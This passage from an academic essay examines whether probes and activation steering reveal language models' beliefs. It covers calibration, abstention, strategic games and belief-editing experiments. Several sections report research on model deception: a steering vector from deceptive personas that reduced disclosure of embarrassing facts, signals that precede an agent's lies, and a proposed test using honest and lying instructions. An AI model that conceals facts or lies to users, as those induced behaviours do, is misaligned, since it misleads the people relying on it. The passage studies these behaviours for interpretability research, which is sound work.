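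Representationalists would look for the state that plays the role of belief, but a model's activations may contain several candidates. Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes that could read both Noor's view of the milk and an all-knowing observer's. Similarly, a probe for a role-playing model might read the character's view or the default assistant's, depending on its labels. Von Klinski and colleagues labelled by the assistant's view because a falsehood can harm a user whether or not the model was in character. This is a sensible choice for a lie detector, but it doesn't show that the model holds the assistant's view while it plays the character.

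Suppose the routing model plays a reckless haulier who thinks every bridge will hold, and a probe returns 0.1 for "The bridge will carry ten tonnes". If the model talks like the haulier but still sends real lorries by another road, the low readout is a better guide to its belief than its words are. If it sends them over the bridge and schedules their later deliveries as if they will get across, the readout may still accurately reflect what the assistant would have thought, but the model is acting on the haulier's opinion.

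## Whether probes separate confidence from readiness to act

How ready people are to act on a claim depends on how likely they think it is and on what they stand to gain or lose. Someone can be 95% sure that a mushroom is edible and still not eat it. A quiz contestant who is only 40% sure of an answer will give it anyway if there is no penalty for a wrong answer.

A language model could likewise have one internal signal for how likely a claim is and another for whether it will act on the claim. Several experiments published in 2026 found signals that seem to divide this way. It is less clear which signal, if either, is the model's credence.

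### Giving an answer and standing by it

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adapts a task from research on rodents. In the original, an animal turns left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. In Kumaran's version, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. In a separate prompt, the model sees its answer and rates how likely it is to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a third prompt, it chooses between giving the answer to an imaginary user and abstaining. The first two prompts don't mention abstaining, so the option can't affect the ratings.

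Kumaran compared these ratings with the probability that the model gave its chosen option when it answered. This option probability is

e^(ℓ_c/T) / Σᵢ e^(ℓᵢ/T),

where ℓᵢ is the log-probability of option i, c is the option the model chose, and T is a constant that Kumaran fitted on other questions to improve calibration.

If a measure of confidence only estimates correctness, it might be expected to predict abstention and correctness about equally well. Kumaran therefore subtracted each measure's AUROC for correctness from its AUROC for abstention. Four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4 31B, answered two sets of questions without reasoning. The difference for the ten-step ratings ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 across the eight pairings. For the option probability, it was near zero or negative in seven of them. Results were similar for four reasoning models, whose ratings predicted abstention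 better than correctness in 15 of 16 pairings.

Ratings can still be credences even if they predict abstention better than they predict correctness. Suppose a model has perfectly calibrated credences, 0.9 for half its answers and 0.6 for the other half, and abstains whenever its credence is below 0.7. Its credences predict abstention with an AUROC of 1, but they predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because most of the 0.6 answers are right and some of the 0.9 answers are wrong. The gap is 0.30, even though the same credences explain both the ratings and the choices.

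To address this problem, Kumaran removed from each rating the part that the option probability could predict. If the ratings were just a noisy version of the evidence for the answer, only noise should have remained. But the remainder still predicted abstention in all eight pairings, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.77, while its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed from the option probability the part that the ratings could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness and abstention, with median AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.63.

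Kumaran concludes that a rating mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. Mistaken beliefs about its own answers could also explain the results. For example, a model that wrongly thought it was bad at chemistry would give its chemistry answers low ratings and withhold many of them, whether or not they were right. Those ratings would be sincere credences. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and claims only that the ratings follow later behaviour more closely than they follow whether the answers are correct.

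### Two directions in Gemma 4

Kumaran also trained two linear probes on Gemma 4's activations at the token just after its answer. One predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other whether the model would later abstain. The model had not yet seen the prompt about abstaining. The table compares their AUROCs with those of probes applied before the model had answered, and with predictions that combined the option probability, the ten-step rating and a rating from 0 to 100:

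| What is predicted | Probe after the answer | Probe at the end of the question | Ratings and option probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 0.66 | 0.53 | about 0.66 |
| Model will abstain | 0.94 | 0.68 | about 0.82 |

The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about the coming decision that was missing from the model's ratings. Most of it appeared only after the model had an answer to assess. Probes of the older Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern.

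The two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles (cosine −0.01). By itself, this is weak evidence that the probes detect separate signals. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are nearly always close to right angles, and the weights of a probe that reaches only 0.66 may be largely noise. Ying and colleagues also found that such angles are a poor guide to whether two probes give similar readouts. A more direct test would measure how well each probe predicts the other's label.

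*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) describes a similar result by Miao and Ungar, who found that a probe's direction for accuracy was nearly at a right angle to the direction behind a model's stated confidence. They then used steering to bring the stated confidence closer to the probe's readout.

Gemma 4's activations also formed two clusters along the decision probe's direction. The smaller held 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% in which the model abstained. A degree of belief would normally vary more gradually, so this looks more like a yes-or-no decision. However, a probe can itself create such clusters when researchers apply it to its own training examples, so the AUROC of 0.94 on held-out cases is the more reliable finding.

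To find out whether signals of this kind affect the decision, Kumaran steered Gemma 4 as it chose whether to abstain. The steering vectors were not the probes' directions. One was the average activation for the 100 answers with the highest ratings minus the average for the 100 with the lowest, and the other used the option probability in the same way. The two vectors partly overlapped, so Kumaran removed from each the part that lay along the other:

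v′ = v − (v·û)û,

where û is the other vector scaled to a length of 1. If the rating vector were (3, 4) and the option-probability vector (2, 0), for example, the remainder of the rating vector would be (0, 4).

Steering towards low confidence along the remainder of the rating vector made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained. Steering along the remainder of the option-probability vector also changed how often it abstained. Readiness to commit therefore seems to depend on the evidence for the answer and on something else that the ratings reflect. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses either of the two directions the probes found.

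### A better forecast than the model's own

Probes trained on correctness often give better calibrated probabilities than the models whose activations they use. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports the clearest figures, which come from questions about news events. The study came from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which trained the main forecasting model, EF-8B. Goodfire's AI research platform, Silico, ran the experiments autonomously with human feedback, and the authors reviewed the designs and findings.

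They measured calibration by sorting forecasts into bands of similar confidence. The expected calibration error is

Σ_b (n_b/N) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in band b and N is the total. Lower is better. The results for EF-8B and two general-purpose models were:

| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
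|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

EF-8B was right 70% of the time when it stated a probability of about 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. Someone who knew these rates could make its forecasts much better calibrated by replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44, without looking inside the model. A probe trained on outcomes can learn the same correction. Since the probe was no better than EF-8B's stated probabilities at distinguishing right forecasts from wrong ones, its better calibration gives little reason to think it found a more accurate belief inside the model.

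The probes of the two GLM models ranked forecasts better than the stated probabilities did, but for GLM-4.7-Flash the advantage was no longer significant after the researchers excluded cases where the reasoning had already revealed an answer or a probability. They also ran a fairer comparison on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. After they corrected the stated confidence for systematic errors, it had a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe, although the probe was still better at ranking.

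EF-8B's stated probabilities were also choices with something at stake, at least if the model cares about its score. The prompt said that a right answer would score −(1 − p)² and a wrong one −1 − p², where p is the stated probability. Like payments that reward people for reporting their credences honestly, this rule gives the model its highest expected score when it states its own credence. On the betting interpretation, if a model is trying to maximise this score and states 0.93, its credence is 0.93. The model is then overconfident, and a readout of 0.70 would be a more accurate forecast but not the model's own credence.

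However, the readouts and the stated probabilities weren't independent. When the researchers removed a news article from the prompt or inserted a false one, the readout of a related probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of 1,792 cases. The directions usually agreed even when the written reasoning showed no sign that the forecast had changed. The probe therefore measured something that responds to evidence much as the model's forecasts do, even if the scale of its readouts came from the outcomes.

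### Good estimates and poor play

Stating a probability is an unusual kind of choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared what probes could decode from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B with the moves these models made in three games. In the first, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent who played each with a fixed probability. The second was a simplified version of poker. The third was The Chameleon, where all players but one know a secret word and try to identify the player who doesn't.

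Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations just before the model acted to predict the true values of hidden facts, such as the opponent's card or the probability of each action. They also asked the models about the same facts. The decoded estimates were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five facts tested. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, which may be because they used a weaker decoding method there. Instead of training a probe, they measured how closely the activation matched the model's own vector for each candidate word.

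A player's best reply is the action with the highest expected payoff, given their estimate of what the opponent will play. Suppose action A yields 6 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B yields 3 and 7. A player who thinks the opponent has a 0.7 chance of choosing A expects 4.8 from A and 4.2 from B, so A is the best reply.

In the repeated two-action games, the best reply to the decoded estimate would have earned Llama more than its own play did in about 95% of cases. Some of these gains would have been very small, but overall Llama achieved only about a third of the improvement over random choice that perfect play would have brought.

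The activations may have contained only a record of the game, from which the probe itself computed the opponent's probabilities, so the result does not show that Llama knew how its opponent played and failed to act on it. The probabilities are close to the shares of past rounds in which the opponent chose each action, and a linear predictor that used only the record estimated them nearly as well as the probe did. Similar predictors stayed near chance on the game's equilibrium, which takes more than counting to work out, so in that case the probe probably did decode something the model had computed. But the comparison of payoffs used the opponent's probabilities, not the equilibrium.

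Sobotka and colleagues reply that their definition of a belief requires only accurate information in a form that the model's later layers could easily read, whether or not the model uses it. That is enough to identify cases where a model fails to use information available to it, but a representationalist would require more before calling the information a belief.

Problems with the probe can't explain the whole gap between belief and action, because the model would also have scored higher by playing the best reply to its own stated estimates. One cause was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best action, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they gave B a much lower probability when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter. This preference isn't an opinion about the opponent, but it can hide a belief from anyone who looks only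 at choices.

A model can also choose well when the estimate decoded from its activations is poor. In an experiment by Sobotka and colleagues, models had to work out which of two types of opponent they faced. As this got harder, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.75 for the larger models to below 0.65, and sometimes close to chance. Yet the larger models chose the best action more often in the hardest version than in the easiest. They may have reacted directly to the payoffs and past moves without identifying the type of opponent.

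More recent models may have less trouble turning estimates into choices. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated estimates and play largely disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't apply probes to that model because OpenAI does not release its activations.

### Confidence over a conversation

Tran investigated what happens to several measures of confidence when a user replies to a model's answer. The main experiment used 200 trivia questions and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Tran trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's first answers were correct, then kept its weights fixed for the rest of the conversation. The other measures were the model's stated confidence, the likelihood of the tokens in its answer, and the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was true. The average changes after the user's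 reply were:

| User's reply | Stated confidence | Token likelihood | Probe | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and offers the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

After the user asked again, the probe's readout rose both when the model switched to the right answer and when it kept a wrong one. For answers that stayed wrong, the average rise was 0.32, even on questions the probe had not seen in training. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, although it was trained to predict whether answers were correct. Llama-3-8B showed a similar but smaller rise. The effect did not hold on new questions for the other four models Tran checked, and most of the analyses were exploratory.

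A readout that rises on a wrong answer could still be measuring credence, since people can also grow surer of a mistake by repeating it. A further test makes that interpretation harder to accept. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers after the user asked again, and the readout had risen on nearly all of them. When Tran then let the model abstain if it wasn't confident, it withheld 94% of these answers. It also withheld 62% of the right answers it had kept, so the offer itself encouraged caution. The disposition to repeat an answer is therefore different from the disposition to give it when allowed to abstain, and a probe may track repetition without predicting whether the model will abstain.

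Tran argues that measures can't all estimate one underlying confidence if they respond to different replies and disagree about the same answer. Disagreement alone doesn't prove this, because two faulty thermometers can disagree about a single temperature. But a constant fault wouldn't change the order of the readings, and here the order changed. After the user pushed a wrong answer, the AUROC of token likelihood for correctness fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while that of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73. At least one of these measures must be responding to something besides a shared confidence.

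### Which signal is the credence

Even if correctness is an imperfect label for a model's credence, the model's choices are not clearly a better one, because they also depend on the stakes. A lorry-routing model with a credence of 0.8 that a bridge will hold keeps the lorry off it when the loss from a collapse is nine times the gain from a safe crossing, but sends the lorry across when the loss and gain are equal. A probe trained on decisions made under the nine-to-one stakes might return a low readout for a bridge that the model expects to hold.

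In Kumaran's experiment, the standard prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and advised the model to be cautious. Removing this passage cut GPT-4o's abstentions on one set of questions from 72% to 35%. Its answers and ratings stayed the same because it had already given them in earlier prompts. The passage may have affected the model's view of its answers as well as its caution. Either way, a probe trained on the decisions would have had very different labels with and without the passage.

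A probe trained on choices can also succeed by detecting a descriptive property of the options. If the routing model usually avoids old bridges, the probe may only be detecting a bridge's age. Researchers could check by giving the model a reason to choose differently, such as an instruction to send an inspector to the bridges most likely to fail. A probe that detects what the model favours should then give the weak bridges high scores, while one that detects age should give the same scores as before. This test would help show whether the probe detects the model's evaluation of the options or only a property of them, but an evaluation still combines belief with desire.

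On the betting interpretation, the decision signal is the better candidate for the credence because it is closer to what the model will do. But a single choice between committing and abstaining shows only which side of a threshold the credence lies on, and Gemma 4's two clusters may contain little more information than that. To measure the credence more precisely, researchers would have to vary the penalty for a wrong answer and record the penalty at which the model begins to abstain on each question. The betting view would gain support if the decision signal predicted those penalties and the correctness signal did not improve the prediction.

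Philosophers who identify beliefs with internal states can favour the correctness signal, provided the model uses it. The signal should stay the same when only the penalties change, and combine with them to produce the decision. Kumaran's steering results give this some support, since a vector based on option probability changed how often the model abstained. The evidence would be stronger if changing the correctness signal itself changed the model's conclusions as well as its decisions. But if a state behind the ratings played this role better, these philosophers should count that state as the credence, even if the correctness signal predicted the truth more accurately.

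For a broad dispositionalist, neither signal is the belief, which consists in the pattern of reports, inferences and choices. Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number fits a capable model's reports and decisions. This doesn't rule out a split between two signals, because their number had to predict the model's outputs, not whether those outputs were correct. Ratings and decisions could agree with each other while a probe for correctness measured something else.

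A sceptic will say that the correctness signal is only information available to an observer. This would be the best description if the probe stayed accurate on questions where the model's answers, ratings and choices were all wrong in the same way, and if changing the activations the probe reads did not affect any of the three.

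## Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Every account of belief gives researchers a reason to change the activations a probe reads and see what happens. If the change doesn't affect what the model does, a sceptic can say the probe found only a record the model doesn't use. Representationalists and functionalists need to know what a state does before they can call it a belief. Those who identify belief with dispositions have a practical reason to run the test, because a probe that reads the basis of a disposition should keep working in new circumstances, while one that reads a by-product may fail once the by-product no longer accompanies the behaviour.

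### What steering can show

When steering changes a model's output, it shows that later layers respond to the added vector. Changing the output is easy in the last layer, where the model scores each token by taking the dot product of the activation h and that token's vector u. Adding a vector v changes the score by u·v, so any vector that raises the score for "yes" more than the score for "no" will make "yes" more likely relative to "no", whatever the vector represents. Researchers often compare steering with adding random vectors of the same size, to check whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. A vector can pass this check and still work by changing how the model talks.

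In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play deceptive and honest characters, then made a vector by subtracting the average activations for the honest characters from those for the deceptive ones. They gave the model 27 scenarios with an embarrassing fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the vector to the model's activations cut the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, and two random vectors had no such effect. But the answers also took on the deceptive characters' manner, so the vector may have reduced disclosure by changing the model's style of speaking. Two small runs with another vector, meant to capture whether the model knows an answer, gave only suggestive results. A vector like that could make a model deny knowing something without removing the knowledge.

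The effect of steering also depends on the strength of the vector. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), a study of signals that precede an AI agent's deceptive choices, the agent was honest most often at a strength of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonesty fell further, but more of the outcomes were invalid. A researcher who counted only lies would have mistaken some of these invalid outcomes for honesty.

Steering can also fail completely, even with a direction that distinguishes lies from honest answers well. *Rift* (2026) found such a direction, with an AUROC of 0.93. Adding it to the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B produced none of the intended false answers on eight facts, at any layer or strength, and at moderate strengths only made its answers less certain. Subtracting it while the model was lying never restored the true answer. These failures don't prove that the model ignores the information the direction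 carries, because it might use that information in a form that the edits didn't reproduce.

### A test of all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria together. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its result) and on the outputs of single attention heads (the units within a layer that each move information between tokens).

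Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour, which supports the view that the models use what the probes read. Coherence was only moderate across models. Training probes on varied data produced truth directions that agreed across subjects, so uniformity depended partly on the training set, as it did in the work of Ying and colleagues.

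The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. This could make later experiments easier to interpret, because the residual stream mixes the contributions of all earlier layers and a head makes only one of those contributions. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the findings fit some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal functionalism. That is reasonable if playing the role of belief requires little. But Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use requires the model to use the representation in a way appropriate for a belief. A reliable change in behaviour is weaker evidence than that, because a vector that simply made the model agree more would also produce one.

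### Two answers competing

Suppose a user tells a model that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York, and then asks for the capital of France. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each answer was present while a model reasoned about questions like this. Instead of training a probe, they copied an activation into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. An answer's dominance is the share of activations from which they could recover it this way.

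The table gives the median dominance of the model's original answer minus that of the wrong answer. Each row covers 300 factual questions:

| What the prompt adds | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
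| The wrong answer, and advice to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The wrong answer, and an order to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Reliable sources moved the measure more than unreliable ones, as they should if it tracks belief. However, the effect differed more between the two instructions about whom to trust than between the two sources (0.49 against 0.18 in Gemma, and 0.14 against 0.07 in Llama). An instruction to defer to the user gives the model a reason to say "New York", but it is hardly evidence that New York is the capital of France. The measure may therefore partly reflect the answer the model is preparing to give.

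To test for a causal effect, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found an activation from which they could recover the rejected answer but not the chosen one. They added it repeatedly during the model's reasoning and stopped before the final answer. The edit succeeded in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, depending on the model, the task and the answer they were strengthening. But they counted any change in the gap between the two answers' final scores as a success if it was in the right direction. For example, a drop in the model's preference for Paris over New York from 4 to 3.5 would count, even though the model would still answer Paris.

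These results show that the copied activations influence the decision, but not that they contain the proposition that New York is the capital of France. Repeated reminders of New York might make a model more likely to name it without giving the model a new belief about France.

### Beliefs that lie on a curve

Steering usually moves activations in a straight line, but they may not move that way when the model's beliefs change. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number came close to the true distribution. The researchers could then treat the centre and spread of its predictions as its belief about the source of the numbers.

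As the centre varied from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve. Steering in a straight line from the activations for 300 towards those for 700 brought the predictions to a centre of 500, but made them much too spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100.

For example, if the activations for centres from 300 to 700 lie on a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the activation for 500 is about (0.71, 0.71). The midpoint of the straight line between the ends is (0.5, 0.5), which is off the curve, so later layers may not treat it as an ordinary belief in 500.

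An edit to a model's activations can have side effects that make its behaviour harder to interpret. For example, an edit meant to raise a model's estimate of a bridge's strength from 10 to 12 tonnes might also make the model less sure of the estimate. If the model then kept a 10-tonne lorry off the bridge, a researcher could wrongly conclude that it didn't use the estimate.

Sarfati and colleagues also distinguish how activations are laid out from how a probe reads them. Suppose the activation moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3) as the model's estimate rises, but the second number also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. A good probe will rely mostly on the first number. Steering along the probe's direction will then change mostly the first number and produce a combination that rarely occurs in the model, so an accurate probe may still be a poor guide to changing the estimate.

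In their experiment, probes could identify the centre with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring centres worked less well the further away other centres were, as expected if the centres lie on a curve. An independent replication found the same curves and the same advantage for steering along them. Even with the original code, it could not reproduce the published figures for how well a probe for one centre can be built from probes for others.

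The study is more informative about steering than about whether belief differs from disposition, because the model's belief about the distribution appears directly in its prediction of the next number. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* controls for this problem by comparing how well probes recover the correct belief with how well they would do if the activations represented only next-token predictions.

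### Changing a belief about what a traveller wants

The most informative experiment so far separates the belief from the choice it should lead to. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, a model recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds and is then shown which flight the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user gives each feature a fixed weight that is hidden from the model.

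Bayes' rule determines what an ideal assistant should believe about the weights θ after round i:

P(θ | rounds 1 to i) ∝ P(choice in round i | flights offered, θ) × P(θ | rounds 1 to i − 1).

The ideal assistant then uses these probabilities to work out which flight the user will probably value most. The researchers compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B that Qiu and colleagues (2026) had trained for an earlier study. One had learned to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other had learned to recommend the flight the user actually preferred. On new cases, the first matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%.

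Separate probes estimated each model's belief about the weights and its policy (the probabilities it gave to the three flights). Both were easier to recover from the first model. When the estimated policy was closer to the ideal, the model's actual choices tended to be closer too, but the estimated belief had no such relation to its choices. The probes alone therefore couldn't show that either model acted on its belief.

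The researchers therefore averaged activations from cases in which the ideal assistant was confident about one feature, such as the user's preference for a low price. They blended this average into the model's activations on new cases and checked whether its recommendation changed when the new belief should change it and stayed the same otherwise. The score gives both kinds of case equal weight, so a model unaffected by the edit would score about 0.5. The first model scored 0.77 and the second 0.52. Random vectors hardly changed the recommendations.

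Editing one token in one layer had no effect, but the successful edits covered 33 tokens and eight layers, so a failed edit at a single place is weak evidence. In the highest layers, a probe could still recover the belief, but edits no longer had the right effect, presumably because the model had already used the information.

The researchers also moved beliefs between the two models. The second model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when it was given the first model's beliefs, and the first model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 when it was given the second's. Both the quality of the beliefs and the way each model used them therefore affected the score. When the researchers put the decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's formula, accuracy rose by only 0.02 for the first model and by 0.09 for the second. The second model seems to have had some useful information that it didn't act on.

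This is better evidence of belief than a general increase in one answer. A preference for low prices favours flight 1 in one case and flight 3 in another, so the edit can't have worked just by making the model more likely to print a certain number. But the edit might have given the model a rule to recommend cheap flights rather than a belief that the user likes them. Both lead to the same recommendations when the model is trying to please the user. They would lead to different ones if the model were asked to pick the flight the user would like least, because the belief would then favour an expensive flight while the rule would still favour a cheap one.

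### Reversing the goal

The same idea gives a general test for telling a credence from a disposition to perform one kind of act. What a person does because of a belief depends on her goals. If she becomes more confident that a bridge will hold, she will be more likely to say so when she is honest and more likely to deny it when she is trying to mislead someone. If only her tendency to say "yes" became stronger, she would say "yes" more often in both cases.

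To put this in a formula, let p be a model's credence that the bridge will hold. A simple description of its answers to "Will the bridge hold?" is

log-odds of "yes" = g × k × logit(p) + a,

where g is 1 if the model is honest and −1 if it is lying, k is a positive number that says how closely its answers follow its credence, and a is its general tendency to say "yes". An edit that raises logit(p) by 1 changes the log-odds by k for an honest model and by −k for a lying one. An edit that raises a by 1 changes them by 1 in both cases.

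A real edit may change the log-odds both through the credence and through the tendency to say "yes". If it changes them by H under an honest instruction and by F under an instruction to lie, the first effect is (H − F)/2 and the second is (H + F)/2. For example, if H = 1.5 and F = −0.5, the effects are 1.0 and 0.5. The calculation assumes that k is the same in both conditions, which may be only roughly true.

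An edit could also make the model more inclined to lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a direction of this kind, which researchers obtained by comparing activations after instructions to lie and to tell the truth. More tasks are needed to tell it apart from a credence. The predictions below are for a bridge that the model already expects to hold:

| Task | Raise the credence that it will hold | Raise the tendency to say "yes" | Raise the tendency to lie |
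|---|---|---|---|
| Say honestly whether it will hold | More "yes" | More "yes" | More "no" |
| Lie about whether it will hold | More "no" | More "yes" | More "no" |
| Say honestly whether it will fail | More "no" | More "yes" | More "yes" |
| Choose a safe route for a lorry | Uses the bridge more | No change | No change |
| Send an inspector to the bridge likeliest to fail | Picks this bridge less | No change | No change |

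Only the credence should produce the whole pattern in its column. The test also works for someone who thinks of credences as betting prices. Raising the credence should make the model pay more for a bet on the bridge when it is trying to win points, and less when told to lose as many as possible.

No published study appears to have steered one truth direction under both honest and lying instructions. The nearest precedent is *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), which trained probes on true and false statements under each kind of instruction. Up to about layer 23, the probes from the two conditions pointed in similar directions. After that, many pointed in opposite directions, and accuracy fell as low as 10% when probes trained in one condition were tested in the other. The paper suggests that the model first estimates whether a statement is true, then reverses the result when instructed to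 lie.

If that is right, the effect of steering should depend on the layer. In layers before the reversal, adding a truth direction should make the model say "yes" more often when it is told to be honest and "no" more often when it is told to lie. In layers after the reversal, adding the direction that a probe learned under honest instructions should produce more "yes" in both cases, because that direction now represents the answer the model is about to give. Finding both patterns in one model would be strong evidence that it computes a truth value and then uses it according to its goal.

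Researchers would have to establish what the model believes and what it is trying to do without relying on the steered answers. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises earlier work for inferring a model's belief from a later answer and its deceptive aim from a pattern of errors. Researchers could start with facts the model asserts consistently and, before steering, check that the instruction to lie reverses its answers.

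Researchers who edit a model's activations would also need to know whose belief they had changed. If a prompt says that a cup is red but Anna thinks it is blue, a capable model can answer questions about both the cup's real colour and Anna's belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, argue that the model stores values like these colours in a shared place and uses a separate mechanism to select the one it needs for each question. An edit to the shared place might therefore change the model's answer about Anna, the cup or both. Asking both questions after the edit would show which answers had changed.

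A direction might pass the question tasks even if it represents only what the model is supposing for the sake of argument. The routing and inspection tasks help rule this out, because such a supposition shouldn't affect where the model sends real lorries. A model that only talks can't do these tasks, and Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that can take actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a suitable setting, a text-based grid world in which researchers know the best action in every state. The paper estimates an agent's beliefs from its activations and reports, infers its preferences from its behaviour, and edits its hidden states. Changing the agent's goal while editing the same belief would turn this experiment into the test described here.

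A direction that passed would not settle which philosophical account is right. A representationalist could call the state it encodes a belief, because the state combines with goals as a belief should. A broad dispositionalist could say that the edit changed the basis of a whole pattern of dispositions, including the disposition to deny the claim when lying. Both could deny that the probe had found only a tendency to say "yes".

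A failed edit would be harder to interpret. The vector might have moved the activations off their natural curve, or the edit might have covered too few tokens, as the first attempts in the flight experiment did. Researchers would need to try several layers and edits that cover more tokens before concluding that the model doesn't use what the probe reads as a belief.
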